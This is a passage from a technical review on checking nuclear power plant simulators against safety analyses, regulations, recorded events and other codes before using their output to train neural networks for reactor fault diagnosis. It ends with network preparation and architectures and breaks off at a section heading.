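The passive cooler is a heat exchanger that removes heat from the reactor water by natural circulation, without pumps. These delays may not be typical of the real plant. In the analysis of excessive feedwater flow, Revision 16 describes the two-second wait for the rods as deliberately long, so a simulator with somewhat shorter delays may be more realistic.

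The logic determines which combination of signals starts an action. In the AP1000, the passive cooler starts when the narrow-range level and the start-up feedwater flow are both low, or when the wide-range level alone is low. In the analysis of a feedwater pipe break, low steam line pressure counts only if at least two of the four channels on a steam generator show it. A basic-principle simulator may have one simulated channel instead of four. Such a simulator could respond correctly when all the instruments work but wrongly when one fails, which matters if the training data is meant to include instrument faults.

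### Comparing a turbine trip with the published event table

In a turbine trip, the stop valves cut off steam to the turbine within about 0.15 seconds. The steam generators can no longer transfer as much heat, so temperature and pressure rise on the steam side and then in the reactor circuit. Westinghouse analysed eight cases starting from full power. They differ in how strongly the core's power responds to temperature, whether the pressuriser spray works, and whether the plant loses off-site power three seconds after the trip.

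| Event | Off-site power available | Off-site power lost at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trips, main feedwater stops | 0 s | 0 s |
| Reactor trip setpoint reached | 5.9–6.6 s, high pressuriser pressure | 3.47 s, low coolant pump speed |
| Control rods begin to drop | 7.9–8.6 s | 4.24 s |
| Reactor circuit pressure peaks | 8.4–10.0 s | 5.9–7.7 s |
| Steam generator safety valves open | 10.5–13.0 s | 14.0–24.9 s |

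To reproduce these times, the researcher has to run the simulator under the analysts' assumptions. The analysts left out the turbine bypass, which normally sends up to 40% of the rated steam flow past the turbine to the condenser. They also left out the power-operated relief valves on the steam generators and the system that rapidly reduces reactor power after a turbine trip. They set the control rods to manual and stopped the main feedwater at the moment of the trip. Many simulators allow such changes. In the IAEA's PCTRAN, a user can right-click on a component to make it fail, and the turbine bypass valve is one of the components shown.

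With these settings, an AP1000 simulator should go through the events in the same order and at similar times. With off-site power available, the four published cases reach the trip setpoint within 0.7 seconds of one another. A simulated trip at nine seconds would differ from the published times by much more than that. The cause might be a wrong pressure setpoint, too much steam space in the pressuriser or a heat transfer model that responds too slowly, and the earlier checks would help to identify it. The document also plots nuclear power, pressuriser pressure, water volume and coolant temperature against time, which allows a closer comparison.

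The researcher should then repeat the run with the plant's normal equipment working. According to the document, coolant temperature and pressure do not rise significantly if the turbine bypass and pressure control work properly, so the high-pressure trip at six seconds should disappear. The researcher should use this second run, rather than the first, as a training example of an ordinary turbine trip.

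NPPAD's ten-second recording interval would be too long for this comparison, because the whole sequence with off-site power available would take up one or two rows of the table. Long transients are also hard to compare, because the IAEA's version of PCTRAN stops after 1,000 seconds, while Westinghouse's table for a loss of AC power runs to 22,152 seconds, or just over six hours. A user can save the state and continue from it, but the IAEA warns that this loses some minor variables and that the effect may grow with each restart.

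### Why a realistic simulator should differ from the accident chapter

Close agreement with the design documents can be a bad sign. A simulator that reproduced the turbine-trip table with its default settings would probably be missing the turbine bypass or some other normal equipment. Its turbine trips would then be much more severe than most real ones, and a network trained on them might not recognise an ordinary turbine trip.

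Accident chapters contain conservative calculations, whereas a classifier needs best-estimate ones, which use the most likely value of each quantity. The conservative assumption depends on the accident. For a loss of AC power, Westinghouse's analysts started with the coolant 7 °F below its normal temperature and the pressuriser 50 psi above its normal pressure. For a loss of feedwater, they started 7 °F and 50 psi below normal, and for a break in a feedwater pipe, 6.5 °F above and 50 psi below. A simulator that starts every accident from the same normal state cannot match all three. A classifier trained on the published curves could learn to identify these accidents from their starting temperature and pressure alone.

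Some conservative calculations alter the order of events. In a real feedwater pipe break, a steam generator could begin to lose water through the break immediately. In the AP1000 analysis, feedwater to both steam generators stops at 10 seconds, and their levels fall equally until one reaches the trip setpoint at 70.3 seconds. The full break opens only then. This delay suits a safety calculation because it leaves the steam generators with as little water as possible when the break opens. But the loss-of-feedwater analysis reaches the same setpoint at 70.4 seconds, so the two accidents look almost identical for the first minute. A researcher who took the pipe-break sequence as typical would conclude that the two faults are indistinguishable at first, and a simulator adjusted to match it would produce misleading training data.

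The analysts also sometimes ignore protective actions. In the analysis of a sudden 10% increase in steam demand, the automatic-control cases reach a reactor trip setpoint, but the calculation continues without a trip. A simulator that trips the reactor at that point may be behaving as the plant would.

The researcher can solve this by comparing two simulator runs with the document. The first run uses the document's assumptions and should reproduce the published results fairly closely, which tests the simulator's physics and settings. The second uses normal conditions and should usually give a milder transient, with differences that the researcher can trace to particular assumptions. If the results hardly change between the two runs, the model is probably missing some of the plant's normal equipment.

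Many faults have no published curve because the accident chapter presents only the worst event in each group. The AP1000 document has no detailed analysis of a loss of electrical load or a loss of condenser vacuum, since the turbine-trip analysis covers the worst consequences of both. These events would still produce different classifier inputs from a turbine trip. A loss of load closes the turbine's control valves instead of its stop valves, and about 5% of the steam load remains because the plant continues to supply its own equipment. For such faults, the researcher can compare the simulator's output only with the written description and the heat balance.

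### The rules for training simulators

Regulators require a similar check of the simulators used to train and examine plant operators. The binding US rule is 10 CFR 55.46 (*Simulation facilities* in the eCFR). A simulator of a specific plant must show the expected response to operators' actions and to the normal, transient and accident conditions it was designed for. If trainees use it to gain required experience of controlling the reactor, its core model must replicate the plant's most recent fuel load. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life, correct discrepancies and show inspectors any test failures that remain uncorrected. The rule sets no numerical tolerances.

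Those are in an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5. In its 2018 edition, the American Nuclear Society (2019) specifies five kinds of performance test:

- steady-state tests, with numerical tolerances
- tests of selected transients
- tests of the scenarios used in training and examinations
- tests of the reactor core model
- tests that compare the simulator with a real event at the plant after it has happened.

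The 1985 edition allowed differences of up to 2% for critical readings and 10% for others. The 2018 edition also dropped a fixed list of malfunctions, because some of them did not apply to new reactor designs. Simulator owners now choose the malfunctions by analysing what their operators need to learn.

The NRC endorses the standard through its Regulatory Guide 1.149. Revision 4, from April 2011, endorses the 2009 edition, which lost its status as a national standard in October 2019. In April 2026, the NRC proposed a fifth revision that would endorse the 2018 edition (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). Owners may use other methods, but according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, they must justify them as equivalent.

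The criteria are less strict for transients than for steady operation. If neither data from a real event nor a prediction is available, NRC's *Simulator FAQs* ask experts to confirm that the key readings in a simulated scenario moved in the expected direction, that no expected alarm or automatic action was missing, and that no unexpected one occurred. The National Energy Administration's Chinese standard has similar criteria but also requires comparison with the plant's actual or best-estimate response, so a conservative safety calculation would not be enough.

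Researchers could apply these criteria to every fault in a training dataset with little effort. The load rejection that Qi and colleagues describe might fail them, because the simulated steam generator level initially moves in the wrong direction. The Chinese standard also requires that instructors receive a warning when a simulation goes beyond the range in which its model is valid. Researchers could delete all readings after that point from a training dataset.

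A simulator can pass these tests and still be unsuitable for training a network. The standard permits differences between simulator and plant that experts judge not to affect the operators' tasks, but a network may rely on exact rates of change that do not matter to an operator.

### PCTRAN compared with NOTRUMP

A researcher without plant data can also compare the simulator with a more detailed code. *Analysis of AP1000 Small-Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Using Reactor Transient Simulator* (Abdellatif, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2025) compares results from the licensed version of PCTRAN with those from NOTRUMP, a Westinghouse system code, for two simulated small breaks in an AP1000.

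PCTRAN reproduced the plant's general behaviour in both cases, but the pressure in the reactor circuit differed between the two programs. Abdellatif and colleagues attribute this to PCTRAN's simplified mass and energy balances and to its model of critical flow. Critical flow is the maximum rate at which water and steam can escape through a break, no matter how low the pressure outside. The escape rate is the term W_LR in PCTRAN's mass balance, so an error in it directly affects how fast the reactor circuit empties and loses pressure.

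The error can then spread to other readings. The AP1000's emergency systems start when certain signals reach their setpoints, and Abdellatif and colleagues found that the plant's response depends on when these systems start. If the simulated pressure falls too slowly, cold water may arrive too late, and the temperatures and levels that follow will also change at the wrong times. A network trained to recognise the order in which readings change might cope with this, but one trained on exact values at fixed times would probably have more difficulty.

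Qualitative agreement therefore supports using PCTRAN to develop and compare diagnostic methods, or to separate accidents with clearly different patterns. It does not show that a network could estimate break size in a real AP1000, because the pressure curve is one of the main clues to size and the two programs produce different curves. The study also covers only small breaks in one design, so it provides no evidence about PCTRAN's simulations of steam line breaks or turbine trips.

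Even if the simulator agreed perfectly with NOTRUMP, both could be wrong about the plant. Two codes can contain the same errors because they share formulas for heat transfer or break flow, or because they use the same wrong value from a design document, such as an outdated valve size. Comparing codes can reveal errors in one of them, but engineers need measurements from plants or test facilities to find errors in both.

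### A safety report for a different plant

Fault-diagnosis studies rarely, if ever, seem to report checking their training data against a safety analysis report. *Thermal-Hydraulic Transient and Containment Response Analysis of a VVER-1200 Reactor* (2026), a related simulation study that does cite one, shows how such a check can go wrong. It used PCTRAN to simulate an extreme accident in a Russian PWR, in which pipes break on the hot and cold sides of the circuit at once, the reactor fails to shut down and the plant loses all AC power. The simulated containment pressure passes its design limit of 5 bar after 90 seconds and reaches 14.93 bar after 300 seconds.

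To validate the model, the researchers compared its core flow with a curve from a safety analysis report and found strong agreement. But the report dates from 1976 and describes San Onofre Units 2 and 3 in California, which have a different design. The curve also covers a loss of power without the pipe breaks. In that case, the flow falls as the coolant pumps slow down, at a rate that depends mostly on the inertia of the pumps and the resistance of the circuit. A match with that curve is therefore almost no evidence that the model correctly calculates the containment pressure, which is the study's main result.

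The study describes all active safety systems as out of action, but the simulator's event log records the containment spray starting at 4 seconds, a diesel generator at 61 seconds and the fan coolers at 193 seconds. These entries may be start signals that had no effect in the model. If the equipment actually ran, the simulated accident was not the intended one, and the run would be mislabeled in a training dataset. Comparing each event log with the intended scenario takes little time and would catch this kind of error.

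For fault diagnosis, a meaningful comparison would use a safety report for the same plant and the same kind of accident, and cover the readings the network receives. A dataset with 17 faults needs a separate comparison for each fault, or at least for each group of faults that depends on the same part of the simulator's model.

### Changes since the documents were written

Over time, a plant comes to differ from its design documents. In the foreword to its 2018 standard, the American Nuclear Society mentions licence extensions and large increases in the rated power of existing plants. A plant with a higher rated power needs more steam flow, so its original heat balance no longer applies. Staff may also have replaced the turbine, changed alarm setpoints or plugged damaged steam generator tubes. Plugging reduces the heat transfer area, so the same reactor power requires a larger temperature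 difference between the two circuits. Deposits in heaters and condenser tubes have similar effects on the turbine side.

The core changes more often than any other part of the plant, because each refuelling alters how strongly its power responds to temperature. The 2009 edition of the training-simulator standard therefore requires new core tests in every fuel cycle, according to the American Nuclear Society's reply to an inquiry. In the AP1000's turbine-trip cases, changing from the weakest to the strongest response delays the reactor trip by less than half a second, which suggests that refuelling has little effect on the timing of that event. The effect could be larger in slower transients, where the core has time to settle at a new power.

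Researchers who work with a plant owner can ask for the current setpoint list, a recent heat balance and a record of modifications, and use them to repeat the steady-state and setpoint checks. Even up-to-date documents omit most effects of wear, such as a valve that closes more slowly than its specification allows. Engineers can detect these effects only by comparing the simulator with recordings from the plant.

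## Checking the simulator against measured events and experiments

Measurements can reveal errors that a simulator shares with the design documents or with another code. Ideally, they come from the same type of plant, cover the same kind of fault and include the readings that the classifier receives. NPPAD's published validation falls well short. Qi and colleagues compared PCTRAN with one measured accident, then judged two more simulations by whether the curves matched what they expected from the physics.

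### Five readings from Fukushima Daiichi

The measured accident was the one at Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which began with the earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The reactor shut down automatically. At 15:37 the tsunami cut off the power, cooling stopped, and the fuel later melted through the reactor vessel. Most instruments failed too, so few measurements survive from the hours that followed. Qi and colleagues quote these:

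| Time | Quantity | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 16:56 | water level in the reactor | about 2.1 m above the fuel |
| 11 March, 20:07 | reactor pressure | 70 bar |
| 11 March, about 23:50 | containment pressure | 6 bar |
| 12 March, 02:45 | reactor pressure | 9 bar |
| 12 March, until venting | containment pressure | 7–8 bar |

They plotted the readings over PCTRAN's curves, found that the two matched, and concluded that this validated the reliability and quality of the PCTRAN data. They did not quantify the remaining differences.

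The main weakness is that Unit 1 is a boiling water reactor, while NPPAD simulates a three-loop PWR. A boiling water reactor boils water in the core and sends the steam straight to the turbine. It has no pressuriser or steam generators, so the comparison cannot have tested PCTRAN's models of them. Those models produce most of the readings that distinguish a tube rupture from a LOCA.

The timing does not match either, because the earliest reading in the table comes from 7,800 seconds after the earthquake and an average NPPAD run ends after about 4,000. The later readings mostly reflect a melting core, but NPPAD leaves out the safety system failures that would normally cause a core to melt.

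Even for a boiling water reactor, five values are a weak test. Seventy bar is roughly the normal operating pressure, and relief valves hold the pressure near that level after a shutdown, so almost any reasonable model would reproduce that reading. The drop to 9 bar is more informative, but Qi and colleagues attribute it to gas leaking from the main steam pipe. A modeller who chooses when the leak starts and how large it is can make the curve pass through both points. The simulation also used assumed conditions for the loss of power, the venting and the later injection of seawater. The match shows that PCTRAN's boiling-water model can follow the broad course of a long accident once a user supplies the main events.

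### A load rejection and a very large break

Qi and colleagues checked the PWR model without measurements. In their simulated load rejection, pressure in the reactor circuit rises with the water temperature, then falls as the pressuriser spray and control rods respond. Steam pressure rises briefly until a valve releases steam to the atmosphere, and the steam generator level oscillates because this valve opens and closes. These responses are plausible, but Qi and colleagues also accepted an initial rise in the level where a real gauge would show a fall, a kind of mistake that is easy to miss when judging curves by eye.

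The second case was a LOCA with a break of 2,300 cm², the area of a round hole 54 cm across. NPPAD sets its breaks as percentages of 100 cm². It has 1,217 runs and twelve graded faults, so the severities apparently range from 1% to about 100%. That would make the validated break about 23 times as large as the largest in the dataset.

Large and small breaks follow different courses. The IAEA's exercises with its own version of PCTRAN include one of each:

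| Event in the simulation | Break of 2,800 cm² | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulators (pressurised water tanks) begin to empty | about 10 s | about 180 s |
| Top of the core uncovered | about 20 s | never |
| Low-pressure injection pumps deliver water | about 40 s | about 950 s |
| Fuel temperature | rises until water covers the core again | falls throughout |

In a small break, the pressure drops over many minutes, at a rate that depends on the flow through the break and on how much heat the steam generators remove. A large break empties the circuit so fast that these two factors hardly affect the pressure in the first minute. Agreement for a 2,300 cm² break is therefore weak evidence of agreement for a 10 cm² break, and Abdellatif and colleagues found that PCTRAN's pressure differed from NOTRUMP's in small breaks.

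PCTRAN may not reproduce the large break correctly either. In a real large break, steam rising around the core blocks the emergency water for a time and carries it out through the break. According to the IAEA, PCTRAN does not simulate this phase. Instead, the injected water collects in the bottom of the vessel from the start, only the top of the core becomes uncovered, and the refilling of the vessel and the reflooding of the core merge into one phase. One would expect this limitation in a model without a momentum equation. Qi and colleagues used a different version of PCTRAN, but the fall and later rise in core level that they describe would fit a simulation with or without the missing phase.

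### Three Mile Island in the IAEA handbook

The IAEA used PCTRAN to simulate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, but it warns that PCTRAN shows only the general scenario and that the simulated variables "do not accurately represent the variables during the real accident". Qi and colleagues also cite this simulation, but describe the changes in its key readings as "accurately presented".

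The accident began when the feedwater stopped. Closed valves kept the auxiliary feedwater from reaching the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened and stuck open. Water escaped through it for hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off because the pressuriser level was rising, and the core was eventually uncovered.

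In the exercise, the user creates most of these events by hand, by closing the auxiliary feedwater valves, stopping a condensate pump, holding the relief valve open at 165 bar and switching off the emergency pumps. The simulator calculates the timing, and the result is badly wrong. At the real plant, the relief valve had already stuck open and the pressuriser level was rising between the first and about the sixth minute. In the simulation, the valve does not open until about 1,500 seconds (25 minutes), when the steam generators have boiled dry.

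Three Mile Island had two loops, like the simulator, not three as the IAEA's explanation states. A more important difference is that Three Mile Island's steam generators had straight tubes and held far less water than the U-tube type in PCTRAN, so they boiled dry much sooner. The late timing therefore does not prove that PCTRAN's equations are wrong, but the exercise cannot validate them either.

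A useful comparison would include the pressuriser level, since its rise during a loss of water misled the operators. A leak at the top of the pressuriser can raise the level there while the rest of the circuit is emptying, and a classifier trained only on ordinary pipe breaks would probably misdiagnose it. The IAEA's plots for this exercise show reactor pressure, fuel and cladding temperature, and hydrogen in the containment, but not the pressuriser level or any measured values.

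The published evidence supports using NPPAD to compare algorithms, which was one of its stated purposes. The evidence includes no measured error for any of the 17 faults in a three-loop PWR, so it cannot show how a network trained on NPPAD would perform in such a reactor.

### How engineers validate a system code

Safety analysts also need to predict accidents that have hardly ever happened. They usually validate a code piece by piece against experiments, then against tests of a whole miniature plant. In the United States, the NRC (2006) set out this process for developers in Regulatory Guide 1.203, which it issued with a companion text for its own reviewers.

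Developers first define what the code has to predict, then assemble experiments to test it against, build the model, and assess whether it is good enough. In the first step, they choose "figures of merit", the results that matter most. Experts then list the physical phenomena in each phase of the accident and rank them by how strongly they affect those results. For example, for the peak fuel temperature in a large LOCA, flow through the break and heat transfer from uncovered fuel rank high, while friction in a steam pipe ranks low. Developers concentrate their testing on the high-ranking phenomena.

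A classifier has different figures of merit, such as pressuriser level, steam generator levels and radiation readings. Fuel temperature is of little use to it because no plant measures it directly. Steam bubbles shrink when steam flow drops, which may barely affect fuel temperature in a LOCA but determines which way a level gauge moves in a load rejection. A code can therefore pass every test of fuel temperature and still generate misleading training data, so researchers would have to rank the phenomena again for each fault, based on the network's inputs.

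The data come from separate-effects tests, which isolate one phenomenon, such as steam and water escaping through a nozzle, and integral tests, which use a scaled-down plant with all its main circuits, usually heated by electricity. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for example, represents a four-loop PWR at full height and pressure but with 1/48 of the volume. BETHSY in France, at 1/100 of the volume, represented a three-loop plant, which is a closer match to the plant in NPPAD.

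Keeping the full height preserves the force that drives water around the loops when the pumps stop. If the designers reduce the heating power and the break area by the same factor as the volume, events should happen at about the same times as in the plant. Some distortion is unavoidable, because a vessel with 1/48 of the volume and the full height is about one-seventh as wide, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much wall. The walls then give up or absorb too much heat for the amount of water. Developers have to show that the code remains accurate at both sizes, because a formula fitted to narrow pipes may fail in wide ones.

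The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. Analysts can run the code many times, drawing each uncertain input, such as the break-flow coefficient, at random from a range that experiments support. The probability that at least one of N runs exceeds the 95th percentile of all possible results is

1 − 0.95^N

For N = 59 this is 0.951, so we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible results are below the highest of the 59. This is why many safety studies use 59 runs.

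Fault diagnosis can use the whole spread of the runs, not just the highest. Suppose the possible pressure curves for a moderate tube rupture overlap with those for a small LOCA. A network trained on one central curve for each fault may confuse the two faults in a plant, even though it will separate them perfectly in tests. Training it on all the runs would show how much of its apparent accuracy depends on the simulator's exact coefficients.

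The NRC approves codes for specific purposes. Its reviewers check that a model is adequate for the accident under consideration, with either an estimate of the uncertainty or a demonstration that the results are conservative. In its guidance on emergency cooling calculations, the NRC accepts the listed models only in a generic sense, and the applicant must still justify using them for a particular plant.

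The same caution applies to system codes in fault-diagnosis research. Li and colleagues report that ARSAC, the code behind their 356 simulated LOCAs, has been verified and validated and can therefore capture the complex behaviour expected in an accident. That is much better support than NPPAD has. But they also had to build a model of the HPR1000 from its design parameters, dividing the plant into nodes and choosing how to connect them. The code's validation does not cover those choices, but comparing the plant model with an integral test or with start-up data from an HPR1000 would check them.

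### Putting a number on the agreement

Engineers often describe agreement between a calculation and an experiment as "good" or "reasonable", which leaves room for wishful thinking. The fast-Fourier-transform-based method, developed at the University of Pisa around 1990, replaces these words with a number. A Fourier transform splits a curve into a constant part and a set of oscillations at different frequencies. The method applies it to the measured curve and to the error, which is the calculated curve minus the measured one. The average amplitude, AA, is the ratio of the two sums:

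AA = Σ |ΔF(f_n)| / Σ |F_exp(f_n)|

Here F_exp(f_n) is the transform of the measured curve at frequency f_n, and ΔF(f_n) is the transform of the error. A perfect calculation has AA = 0. Analysts calculate AA for some 20 to 25 readings and average the results, weighting each reading by its importance for safety and how accurately it can be measured. An average up to 0.3 counts as very good, 0.3 to 0.5 as good, 0.5 to 0.7 as poor and anything higher as very poor. The usual requirement is an average below 0.4, with AA below 0.1 for the pressure in the reactor circuit.

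Real comparisons use hundreds of points or more, but four are enough to show the calculation. The figures here are invented:

| Reading | Measured | Simulated | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure (bar) | 150, 130, 110, 90 | 150, 136, 118, 92 | 0.04 |
| Steam generator level (%) | 50, 44, 48, 50 | 50, 56, 52, 50 | 0.18 |

The pressure errors are 0, 6, 8 and 2 bar. Their transform has amplitudes of 16, 8.9 and 0, which add up to 24.9. The transform of the measured pressures has amplitudes of 480, 56.6 and 40, which add up to 576.6. The ratio 24.9 / 576.6 is 0.04, so the simulated pressure easily meets the requirement.

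The level is more worrying because the simulation moves it in the wrong direction. The measured level drops by six points and recovers, while the simulated level rises by six points and comes back down. Even so, the AA is only 0.18, which would help the total to pass. The AA is this low because the constant part of the curve, a level of around 50%, dominates the sum in the denominator. If the analyst first subtracts the starting value of 50 from both curves, the AA becomes 2.0, which clearly fails.

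Researchers usually rescale each reading before training, so fault-diagnosis networks respond mostly to changes. Calculating AA on each reading's deviation from its starting value is more informative for these networks, although the usual acceptance limits would no longer apply. The time window also affects the result, because a long stretch of steady readings can dilute a brief but important error. A researcher should therefore calculate AA over the same window that the network receives and report it for each reading, with the total as a supplement.

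### Start-up tests and recorded trips

Experiments in miniature plants can test a simulator's physics, but the best data for testing how well it represents a particular plant comes from that plant. Before a new unit enters commercial service, its owner tests it at increasing power levels. These tests usually include load changes, load rejections, turbine trips and the loss of reactor coolant pumps. The staff know exactly when each disturbance started and what state the plant was in, and they often record more readings, at shorter intervals, than in normal operation. For example, the first few seconds of a recorded load rejection would show which way the steam generator level should move.

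Later trips add evidence about the plant as it ages. The plant computer records each trip, and owners already compare their simulators with such events under the 2018 training-simulator standard. Researchers who work with an owner could request those recordings.

These sources cover only some of the faults in a list like NPPAD's. Modelers can use them to check simulated turbine trips, load rejections and losses of power. But eight of NPPAD's 17 faults are pipe breaks or tube ruptures, which no owner would cause deliberately, so the evidence for them has to come from test facilities and the few real accidents.

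The Ginna tube rupture of 1982 would be a good event to check the simulator against, because Ginna is a two-loop Westinghouse plant, similar in layout to the IAEA's generic simulator. A researcher could adjust the simulated rupture until the leak matched the estimate for Ginna, then compare the simulated pressuriser pressure and level in the first minute, and the time of the reactor trip, with those recorded at Ginna. The researcher would also have to allow for Ginna's inaccurate pressure gauge and, after the first few minutes, repeat the operators' actions in the simulation.

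Readings used to tune a simulator cannot also validate it. If a researcher adjusts the break flow until the simulated pressure curve matches the measured one, the match shows only that the adjustment worked. Other readings from the same event provide a partial test, and a second event not used for tuning provides a better one.

### A valve that stayed open in the simulator

Even an owner's full-scope simulator can differ from its plant without anyone noticing. NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), an inspection report on a PWR in South Carolina, documents such a case. On 28 March 2010, a power cable failed and caught fire. The voltage dropped, a reactor coolant pump slowed, and the reactor tripped. One of the two safety-related electrical buses lost power for about ten seconds until an emergency diesel generator took over.

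When the power returned, a valve called FCV-626 closed. Cooling water flows through it to protect the reactor coolant pump seals if their main cooling fails, and damaged seals can leak reactor water. The operators did not expect the valve to close and took 39 minutes to notice. On their simulator, the valve stayed open after a loss of power because its model depended only on the water flow through it, not on the electrical supply.

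The actual cause was that a relay reset too late. This relay closes the valve when the return flow is too high, which would indicate a ruptured heat exchanger. The relay and the valve's motor lost power together, and without power the relay moved to its "close" position. When power returned, the motor started to close the valve before the relay had reset, and the closing circuit then kept itself on.

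The design documents would not have helped much, because a plant procedure named the wrong power source for the flow switch's control circuit and some drawings contained wiring discrepancies. Measurements from a 2008 test did reveal the problem, but nobody followed it up. During that test, the same bus switched to its diesel generator, and the plant's data showed FCV-626 closing at about the same moment, although the cooling flow was stable. Staff reopened the valve about two hours later. Comparing that recording with a simulator run of the same test could have exposed the error two years before the fire.

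A network trained on the Robinson simulator would have learned that this cooling flow continues after the bus loses power, but in the real event the flow stopped. In the simulator, the valve would have closed only on high flow or a containment isolation signal, so the network might have reported that an intact heat exchanger had ruptured.

Another malfunction that night could not have appeared in any simulator built from the design. The pumps that supply the seals' main cooling should have switched automatically to a second water tank when the first ran low, but they did not because a circuit module installed in 2008 had the wrong jumper settings. The test after installation was too limited to reveal the error.

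The crew's training had also misled them. In one simulator exercise, the loss of a coolant pump and a trip from 50% power had led to automatic emergency injection. The real event began at full power, where that outcome is less likely, and injection was approaching because steam kept flowing after the trip and cooled the reactor water. Two of the crew took it for the normal result of losing a pump. The simulator may have been right about 50% power, but the exercise did not match the plant's starting state. Training a network on data from a single power level carries the same risk.

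### Leaking valves and rarely practised events

The NRC found similar problems at River Bend, a boiling water reactor in Louisiana, after a reactor trip on 25 December 2014. According to NRC's *River Bend Station* (2015), the simulator incorrectly modelled leakage through the feedwater regulating valves, the alarms for the loss of a power supply to the protection system, and the behaviour of a valve controller used at start-up. As a result, it did not correctly show how feedwater flow and reactor water level respond after a trip. The NRC concluded that this had taught the operators wrong expectations and complicated their response. It classed the finding as having low to moderate safety significance, and the owner, Entergy, agreed that it had violated the simulator rule.

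These errors at Robinson and River Bend all involved power supplies, a relay, leaking valves or a controller, rather than the physics of boiling water or broken pipes. An experiment in a scaled test facility would not include these things, so a simulator could score well on every integral test and still make all of the same errors. Simulations of turbine-side faults are probably the most prone to them, because the sequence of readings in those faults depends heavily on valves and controllers.

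Such errors can go unnoticed longest in situations that crews rarely practise. After Robinson, NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02* gave inspectors examples of such situations, including extended losses of instrument air, cooling water or DC power, and fires that force operators to switch off equipment. Researchers who generate training data by running a long list of malfunctions will reach situations that few instructors have examined. Owners keep records of known discrepancies between simulator and plant, and asking for these before generating the data would at least show which readings to leave out.

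## Training the network and reading its test scores

Once the recordings are ready, researchers scale the readings, choose signals, cut the recordings into windows, divide the runs into training and test sets, and train the network. They then report its score on the test set. Most published scores are above 90%, but they come from very different tests, some of them easy.

### Preparing the readings

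The readings first need a common scale. In the CPR1000 data of Fang and colleagues, coolant flow is in tonnes per hour and steam generator level in metres, so the flow figures are far larger and would dominate the training. Fang and colleagues convert each reading x to a value between 0 and 1:

x_norm = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values of that reading. They should come from the training runs alone, because including the test runs would reveal information about those runs during training. The most severe fault in the data also affects the scale. If a large break takes the reactor pressure from 155 bar to 5 bar, a leak that lowers it by 1 bar changes the scaled value by less than 0.01, which a network can easily miss.

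Researchers usually choose the signals based on experience. Li, Li and Qiu (2022), in *Post-hoc Interpretability Based Parameter Selection for Data Oriented Nuclear Reactor Accident Diagnosis*, began with 38 parameters for simulated loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) in the HPR1000, then used the trained network to find the 15 that mattered most.

The window has to be long enough to show how a fault develops, but a long window can dilute a sudden change with minutes of steady readings. Fang and colleagues compared widths of one to five minutes and chose two minutes, based on the averages and fluctuations of three readings in a simulated LOCA. The best width for a slower fault could be different. Their window moves forward one second at a time, so a 15-minute run gives 781 overlapping windows. Each window contains 26 signals at 120 moments, or 3,120 numbers.

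### A convolutional network

Fang and colleagues' network, published in 2024, starts with a temporal convolutional network. This slides small filters along the window. For one signal, the output of a filter at second s is

F(s) = f(0) · x_s + f(1) · x_(s−d) + … + f(k−1) · x_(s−(k−1)d)

where x_s is the reading at second s, k is the number of readings that the filter combines, and d is the gap between them. Training sets the weights f. With k = 2, d = 10 and weights of 1 and −1, for example, the filter subtracts the reading of ten seconds ago from the current one, so its output is negative while the pressure is falling. The filters use only current and past readings, so the network can also run on live data.

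Widening the gap from layer to layer lets a few layers cover a long period. Fang and colleagues settled on filters that combine five readings. Five layers with gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds would cover 125 seconds, slightly more than the window. With 1-second gaps throughout, covering the same period would take about 30 layers.

The next part, self-attention, compares parts of the window with one another and gives more weight to the informative ones. For instance, it can combine an early drop in pressuriser pressure with a later rise in one steam generator's level. A residual block then applies two more convolutions and adds the result to a processed copy of its input, which makes a deep network easier to train. The last layer outputs probabilities for four conditions: normal operation, a LOCA, a main steam line break and a tube rupture.

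This design assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs in the window, which is reasonable because a fault can start at any time. It also assumes a fixed interval between readings. If a plant computer recorded every two seconds instead of every second, the same fall in pressure would look twice as fast in the network's input.

### A graph attention network

A graph attention network works on a set of points, called nodes, with connections between some of them. In many diagnostic designs, the nodes are instruments and the connections represent physical or statistical links. The abstract of Stefenon and Yow's 2026 study describes this kind of graph, but in the method section each node is a sample of the plant's readings at one moment, and the network connects it to the samples with the most similar readings.

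Each layer updates every node from its neighbours:

z_i = W · h_i

e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [z_i, z_j])

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

h_i (new) = σ(Σ_j α_ij · z_j)

The vector h_i describes node i, and W and a are weights that training adjusts. The score e_ij measures how relevant neighbour j is to node i. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The third equation turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, passed through a nonlinear function σ.

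Stefenon and Yow used an automatic search to choose eight layers, each with five sets of these weights working in parallel. The design depends on samples with similar readings belonging to the same class. This holds for severe faults, whose readings are far from normal, but is less certain for a small tube rupture and a small LOCA, whose early readings can resemble each other more than they resemble later readings from the same accident. The graph connects samples only by similarity, so it contains no information about which pipe leads to which vessel.

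### Adjusting the weights

Both networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ ln(p_true)

where p_true is the probability that the network gives to the correct condition, and the sum runs over the training examples. A probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, 0.55 adds 0.60, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count heavily. An algorithm called Adam calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Fang and colleagues went through their training data 100 times in batches of 128 windows. Li and colleagues also wanted to estimate the size of the break, so they added the squared error in size to the loss.

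A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples. To discourage this, both designs use dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step. Researchers also watch the loss on a separate validation set. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the network is memorising.

### Keeping each run on one side of the split

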